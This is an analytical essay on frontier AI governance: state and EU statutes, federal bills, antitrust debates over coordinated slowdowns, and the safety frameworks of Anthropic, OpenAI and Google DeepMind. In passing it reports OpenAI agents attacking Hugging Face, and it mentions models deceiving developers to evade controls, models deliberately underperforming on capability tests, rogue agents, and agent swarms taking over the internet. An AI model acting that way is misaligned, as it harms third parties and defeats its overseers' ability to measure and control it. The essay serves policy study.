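The company must then follow its own framework. Failing to do so violates the statute, which makes the policy a binding commitment. If a developer's framework promises outside testing before release and the developer skips it, the state no longer has to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the promise, only that the company broke its own rule. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework.

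Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm, and injuries that result from stolen weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident in July injured nobody, so any duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much extra risk that revealed.

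Only the state's attorney general can sue for these violations, not rivals or members of the public, although employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for whistleblowing. A court may impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Even the smallest company in the "large" category earns that much in less than a day, so bad publicity and the cost of litigation are likely to deter it more than the fine does. The statute does not give California the power to stop a release.

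A developer can also rewrite its framework without permission, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 therefore punishes a company that secretly breaks its promise more effectively than one that openly lowers its standard. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He concludes that companies may give the state one document while treating another as the real one. If the legal document is the weaker of the two, the stricter promises remain voluntary.

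### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's statute closely but gives developers less time to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition, which was the duty that did not depend on what a company chose to promise. Amodei classes Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation, along with the California and New York laws. Anthropic supported all three.

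The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting duties that do not depend on a developer's own framework. A developer whose model could pose systemic risks must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose systemic risks.

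A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act and have to satisfy the European Commission by other means. By contrast, a company that stays out of SAFA escapes its rules altogether. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

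| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
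| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. A fine that large could affect when the company releases a model, while either state's fine probably would not. These are maximum penalties, however, and the Commission has been able to impose its own only since August 2026.

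### The federal bills

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. Congress had several bills before it in early December 2026, including the three that Hashim, Irwin and Ford judged the strongest. None of the bills, including the FRONTIER Act, had become law.

Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. A version it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press in September. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. This is weaker than Amodei's request two months later that an agency do the blocking. A judge would protect developers against arbitrary decisions, but the model could be released before the case was decided. Cimino said some of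 Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

The draft caused more trouble over preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. Cimino argued that Congress should override state rules on AI safety only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* replies that the draft contained no such standard. The strength of the federal standard matters for the view that only law can bind rivals, because a weak federal statute that cancelled SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave developers less bound than they are now. In November Amodei asked for federal law to act mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of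 reasonable care, even if they had complied with every new rule.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal, offers an alternative to regulating how companies develop AI. It would require developers to disclose their safety practices, rely on the courts to compensate people for harm, and bar certain kinds of state AI law for three years.

The politics may soon change, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and a spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer has said that they will make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans, having seen the consequences of inaction, will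 cooperate. Amodei's own plan was received coolly outside Anthropic (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

### Whether law is too slow, too local or too rigid

Some AI laws have taken effect much faster than others. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before its duties begin. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. The Commission could not fine a developer under those rules until more than five years after the proposal.

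Amodei has argued against legislative delay. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports his warning in June that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. If his September forecast is right, a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. To act before then, a new Congress would have to pass a law, override a veto and equip an agency within months. Only voluntary measures would then be available in time, and people who hold the second view need them to work at least for a while. Amodei accepts this, and hopes that Anthropic's experience will show lawmakers what pacing looks like in practice.

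Another problem is that a country's laws have limited reach abroad. Hot Air objects that Amodei's rules would bind only American developers, and Trump has used the risk that China will catch up as an argument for lighter regulation. A country can partly address this by setting conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does, so a foreign company that wants American customers would have to pass American tests. But this works only for rules about release. A Chinese developer could ignore the parts of Amodei's plan that slow development most, such as a limit on training or a 90-day wait before internal use, without breaking any American law.

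He relies on export controls to fill the gap. The United States would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft. If these measures kept Chinese developers far enough behind, American ones could slow down without being overtaken. It is uncertain how much time this would give them, and the controls would have to hold for as long as the slowdown lasted. Researchers at the AI Futures Project had earlier described a plan that began with an international agreement, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. A country that already had thresholds and inspectors would at least have something specific to offer in negotiations.

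Opponents also fear that Congress will write today's guesses into law. The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* argues that governments should often wait to see where a new technology causes problems, much as an investor may pay to keep an option open. The article dates from early 2025, before the incidents of 2026 revealed some of those problems. Waiting is also a poor strategy if the first serious failure could be catastrophic. The concern about rigid rules is harder to dismiss, because a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review notes. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

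The usual reply is to put the duty in the statute and leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds both work this way. The law then works only as well as the agency does, and some of SAFA's planners already doubt that CAISI has enough resources. Sanger calls the centre a bit player in current debates and notes that Britain has a far larger and more powerful counterpart. If Congress gave CAISI new powers without more staff, it would have to rely on the companies' own experts.

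### What joint research would still do

A statute would need research to design its tests, just as voluntary promises do, and many of the people who know how frontier models fail work for the companies. Joint research would therefore supply much of the evidence a regulator used to set and revise thresholds. The developers have already agreed in the White House accord to meet regularly on standards and best practices. Under a statute, they would bring proposals to an agency that could reject them, which would make the developers less likely to settle on tests they all expected to pass.

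Legal duties could also make companies less frank. A developer that tells rivals about a dangerous flaw may create evidence for a lawsuit or an investigation. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. Researchers will be able to see which failures recur, but the summary may leave out the technical detail they need to reproduce them, so direct exchanges between developers would remain useful. An article in Lawfare suggests that federal antitrust authorities could issue guidance saying they would weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research rather than treat it as automatically illegal.

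Amodei's waiting period could create an opportunity for joint safety research. His plan would probably include narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work, so for two or three months developers could use a new model to study safety but not to build its successor. Someone would have to decide which work qualified. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic for making this decision itself under its voluntary 14-day rule. If an agency decided instead, joint projects would have an advantage over private ones, because a company would have little reason to disguise work on its own next model as a study whose results went to every competitor.

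## The view that rivals may share research but should not agree to slow down

Amodei wants the law to slow every frontier developer, but his September essay also asked that the companies be allowed to agree on limits among themselves. People who hold the third view oppose such an agreement. Some, including two of President Biden's antitrust enforcers, accept joint safety work but object when rivals start to agree on how fast each will move. Others, including the heads of competing AI companies, distrust almost any rules that the leading developers write together.

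### Sharing research without agreeing on pace

Jonathan Kanter ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe and secure products. He also sees no need for an antitrust exemption, because the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

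Suppose a developer discovers a series of instructions that gets its model to help with a cyberattack. It can send the instructions and a remedy to its rivals, and each can decide how to respond. One may fix its model in a day, while another postpones a release. If the companies instead agree not to release any model before March, customers cannot use one that was ready in January. Mondaq therefore treats exchanges about vulnerabilities, misuse, incidents and defences as much safer than discussions of release dates, spending on training or the pace of innovation.

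This position keeps much of the benefit of joint research with little effect on competition, and it leaves any company free to slow down alone. Anthropic delayed its next training run and OpenAI paused work in September, but both delays were limited. A Lawfare article from June quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which suggests it would do more if its rivals assured it that they would too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reports a growing belief among the leading developers that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage.

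Shared research can also be hard to distinguish from an agreement to slow down. If three developers adopt a safety test that takes three months to pass, they have delayed their releases without agreeing on a date. Kanter's distinction works for simple cases, but it doesn't resolve whether rivals may adopt a test they all know will delay them. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by asking for a slowdown. According to Clubic, he believes they could have emphasised common safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition.

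Joint research can also lead rivals to agree to do too little. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warns that AI developers could face a similar accusation if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

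In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They would still let safety talks continue, under a structure they propose as a stopgap until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and justified them on safety grounds. Because the Chamber chose the panel, the answers don't show how common each opinion is among specialists.

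The main practical objection is that fear of an investigation may deter companies from even lawful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear may prevent joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources that would demonstrably help. The fear has not stopped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from talking, but talks are easier to defend than a detailed exchange of test results, so it may still limit what they share.

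Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would address this fear. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would cover much of the sharing Kanter has in mind, but not an agreement to slow down.

### Khan's case for enforcing existing law

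Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, would pressure each developer separately. She argues that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. For example, a developer that sells AI agents without adequate ways to detect and stop rogue ones might be committing an unfair or deceptive practice. Laws against hacking and defective products also apply.

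A company that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to hold back an unsafe model, whatever its rivals do. Khan therefore sees little value in the companies' promises to one another. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she calls the White House accord "laughably toothless".

Khan is also concerned about how closely the companies are tied. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter from aicentral, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. An investor that also sells its own AI products may prefer a comfortable market to one in which the companies expose each other's failures. She wants federal and state officials to examine such relationships, which she says could already be undermining accountability.

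Khan's approach has weaknesses. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and she concedes that they could take a long time. She also doubts that the Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission will seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president. If she is right, enforcement would fall largely to the states, some of which are already considering whether AI companies and their executives could be criminally liable.

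*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rules set in advance are likely to work better than lawsuits and other enforcement after the fact. The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products* reports that Khan sees a possible role for supervision, for duties to treat customers equally, and for structural separation, which prevents a company from owning certain related businesses. Her position is compatible with much of the case for legislation, but she opposes using the debate about new laws as an excuse for not enforcing existing ones.

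### How a joint delay could profit the companies

The economic argument against a pacing agreement holds even if everyone involved is sincere. Two leading developers might each earn $20 billion a year from subscriptions and plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly because each would lose customers if only the other had one. If both go ahead and keep the same customers, each has spent $10 billion without increasing its revenue. If they agree to wait a year, each keeps its revenue and postpones the cost, while customers pay the same price for older models.

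AI companies that are losing money would welcome the savings from a slowdown. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four customers filed a federal lawsuit in September accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of an illegal deal to slow development. The customers say the deal will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. The companies' leaders had publicly supported a slower pace, but that alone does not prove they had made a deal.

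A delay could also protect the leaders' position. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If every company stopped, that gap would last as long as the freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commissioner, told NPR that companies shut out in this way can only sell themselves to a leader or close.

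During a freeze, a newcomer with a model that was easier to control could not use it to win customers, so the leaders would feel less pressure to match it. A common safety standard could also reduce that pressure if companies did no more than it required. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on a company gaining an advantage by being more careful than its rivals, and no company gains one if all of them adopt the same safeguards at the same time.

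Whether a delay protects the leaders depends on who has to observe it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped for three months and Bellamy's institute did not, the institute would be about three months behind them instead of six. Cartels in other markets have the same problem, because outsiders can expand when the members cut back. A voluntary agreement among the leaders might therefore help their challengers, unless the challengers lacked the chips or money to take advantage of it.

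This is why Ferguson, the current Federal Trade Commission chair, worries about pairing an exemption with regulation. The exemption would let the leaders slow down together, and regulation could keep others from overtaking them in the meantime. He said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both, The Indian Express reports. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

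An honest slowdown would also meet Ferguson's test, because companies that feared a catastrophe would want to coordinate and want the law to cover any developer that refused. A better test is whether they accept terms that would make them lose money or control. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. His November outline would keep companies liable for careless harm even if they followed every new rule, and would let an agency block their models. A company that only wanted protection from rivals would have little reason to ask for either, though it might still expect to bear the burden more easily than its competitors could.

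### The fear of regulatory capture

Critics of agreements to slow AI development fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. They worry that an AI regulator would protect the companies whose experts helped set it up. Airline regulation is a standard example of capture. According to Townhall, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not approve any new trunk carriers, or major airlines, in 40 years.

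In a blog post quoted by The Indian Express, Gomez says the rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". His company, Cohere, later signed the Paris call, so he does not oppose every shared commitment. NPR quotes his co-founder, Nick Frosst, making the narrower point that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few developers with the most computing power, capital and distribution.

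David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers and vehicles. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also said that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

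Sacks's remarks are weak evidence of a cartel. Amodei published his proposal and asked the government to take part in the discussions, whereas companies that fix prices usually try to keep officials out. An open agreement can still be harmful, however, even if a government approves it. The more specific charge against METR, if it were right, would be a reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the evaluators, but not to do without them.

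The cost of compliance is a more serious concern. A $5 million audit would take 0.01 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that such burdens will destroy new companies. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where the same audit would cost 1 per cent. As with the exemption in Hassabis's plan, a company would lose this relief once it grew past the threshold.

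Public attention also makes capture harder, because an industry wins favours most easily when few people notice. The request for an exemption attracted a great deal of attention. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had described his own request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

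This scrutiny protects the public best while Congress is debating a law. Fewer people will be watching when a committee revises the definition of a frontier model or decides what counts as a passing score, and those decisions could matter just as much. The airline board served the established carriers for decades after the debate over its creation ended.

### Whether customers already make companies careful

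Zuckerberg argues that even without coordination, each company has a strong incentive to correct its models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. According to Clubic, he compares AI to cars, saying that a manufacturer that refuses to sell a faster car until it can make the car safe has not given up on building better ones. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wants each company to take responsibility for its own products and rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

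Zuckerberg is right about faults that customers can see. A business that loses files to a careless AI agent can switch to another supplier and warn others. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, grants that developers also have strong reasons to avoid catastrophic failures, which would damage their reputations and provoke regulators.

But customers cannot easily observe the risk of a rare disaster. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, there is a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). During those years the model would look just as safe as one with a risk a hundred times smaller. Car buyers can consult crash tests and accident records covering millions of vehicles, and car makers must meet legal safety standards. Frontier models have no comparable record, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

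Some of the danger also arises before a product is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so customers could not have prevented the attack by choosing a competitor's product.

The victims of a failure may not be customers. Suppose a company can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain. But if the company has only $200 billion to pay damages, its own expected cost is at most $200 million, and early release is profitable. This is a problem for both Khan's reliance on liability and Zuckerberg's reliance on customers. Criminal charges might deter executives when damages would not, but only if they thought prosecution was likely.

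One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected both Zuckerberg's optimism and an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate. The expert thought major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and therefore wanted regulation in advance.

### Who stands to gain

Nearly every company in this debate has money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing, and a rule that slowed its challengers could have made those shares more attractive. But the call could also have alarmed investors who were paying for rapid growth. OpenAI's decision to delay its listing to 2027, partly over safety, had a cost, although a company that is losing money may have other reasons to wait.

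Opponents of coordination have interests of their own. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, according to Townhall, so it can afford an expensive race for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Cohere and the Institute of Foundation Models want time to catch up. Nvidia could lose chip orders in a slowdown. ETV Bharat reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves and that regulation could slow innovation.

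Perplexity, an AI search company, told NPR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that would protect its market position. Zuckerberg and Huang deserve the same scepticism, because the looser regulation they ask for would protect their own market positions.

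## Whether safety commitments hold under competition

With so much money at stake, a company's statements are weaker evidence than what it did when a safety promise became expensive. Safety frameworks have the longest record. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven other developers that have published one.

### How a safety framework works

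A framework sets a capability threshold, a test for it, and a safeguard the company must have in place once a model crosses the threshold. It also names who decides whether the safeguard is good enough and who may change the framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical safety commitment. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the person could have done using the tools of 2021, so the threshold does not rise as other AI models improve. OpenAI first runs automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a closer study. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. It might train the model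 to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse, or give access only to people it trusts. It must also protect the model's weights from theft.

The panel judges whether the safeguards are sufficient but can only make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can do so without the panel. The board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also responsible for the company's revenue, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

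OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies during development as well as at release. In cybersecurity, a model would reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not worked out safeguards for that level when it published the framework in April 2025, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

The capability test is often the least reliable part of a safety commitment. A model may score low because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or because it deliberately underperformed. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. When test results are unclear, the company itself judges whether its rule applies.

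### Three frameworks compared

The current safety commitments of the three largest developers share a basic structure, but they differ on when development must stop and who is accountable.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
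| When development must stop | In two situations that depend on competitors | At the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | If Google judges the security around the model inadequate |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who handles changes | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership decides, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them |

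The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public mission.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the vaguest about who decides whether to accept a model's risk. If Google released a model that critics considered unsafe, they could not tell from the text which official had accepted the risk. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new warning thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for generally not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

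The thresholds are also hard to compare. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. If a developer normally uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its methods three times as efficient, its combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

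One of OpenAI's measures for its Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up, meaning that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. Google's lower threshold for automated research requires only that progress accelerate "substantially". A developer whose progress tripled because of AI would roughly meet Anthropic's definition, might meet Google's, and would fall short of OpenAI's fivefold measure.

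Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing overall progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. The definition matters because several of Anthropic's strictest duties apply only to models above this threshold.

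Like Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) has a separate document on legal compliance. Published in May 2026, it explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further, and these are probably still voluntary.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies' frameworks take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

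Google's clause does not commit the company to an announcement. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are as capable as Google's and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

Marginal risk is the extra danger from one more model, given those already available. Suppose one poorly protected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from zero to 2 per cent, and a second raises it to 2.2 per cent. The company that releases second can excuse its decision by truthfully saying that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Its rival could have said the same if it had released second, but the risk would have stayed at zero if both had held back.

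Anthropic divides its policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix then sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a model above the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
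- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, although commercial pressure would probably be greatest there. Anthropic could still pause, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. If it went ahead mainly because its rivals were no safer, its board and the trust would have to approve the decision, and it would have to explain the comparison in public.

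### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic pledged in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic kept the pledge when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, but loosened some related rules. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. The threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt became a "checkpoint", which leads to further study and preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

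Anthropic listed four ways in which it had not fully met the requirements of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these minor lapses, but they also show that a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing them.

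Anthropic made a more important edit in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The new security standard no longer required it to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The old one had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. The policy still led the company to add real protections to a product. Anthropic considered those protections adequate, so it never had to choose between keeping its pledge and meeting a release date.

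Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped while others continued could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it dropped the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose.

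Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds that could trigger a halt, danger might build up gradually with no single moment to raise the alarm. The company's reasoning assumes that a careful developer at the frontier reduces risk by more than it adds by intensifying the race, but Amodei concedes that the leading company speeds up the field.

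In Anthropic's favour, a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives rivals little assurance. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to acknowledge in it when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself publicly. By April it had met two of the goals, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal study of its data-retention policies. Both were useful, but meeting them didn't require Anthropic to give up revenue from a finished model.

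### The delay Anthropic announced in November

Nine months after removing the pledge, Anthropic paused anyway, postponing pretraining (the main training run) of its next model until at least January 2027. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will also assign more than 100 additional engineers to safety, according to Deutscher, and replace outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

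Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required any of this. Amodei said American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", a gap too small to count as the significant lead that would trigger Anthropic's first commitment to delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei also said no security incident had prompted the decision. If so, Anthropic did more than its own rules required. That counts against the idea that a company will slow down only when a rule requires it, but it also suggests that the written pledge was not the reason for the decision.

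Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". A six-week wait would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. The lost sales would come later, however, because Anthropic had released two frontier models earlier in November and could keep selling them. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately.

The announcement also came two weeks after Anthropic raised money in the largest stock-market debut on record. Its shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors did not punish the delay severely, but the rise does not show that they welcomed it, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

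Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is a smaller sacrifice. It applies only when a model "advances the frontier", and the rule does not prevent Anthropic from selling the model during the wait.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed more directly from things that had gone wrong. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

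On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for successful actions. The company was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

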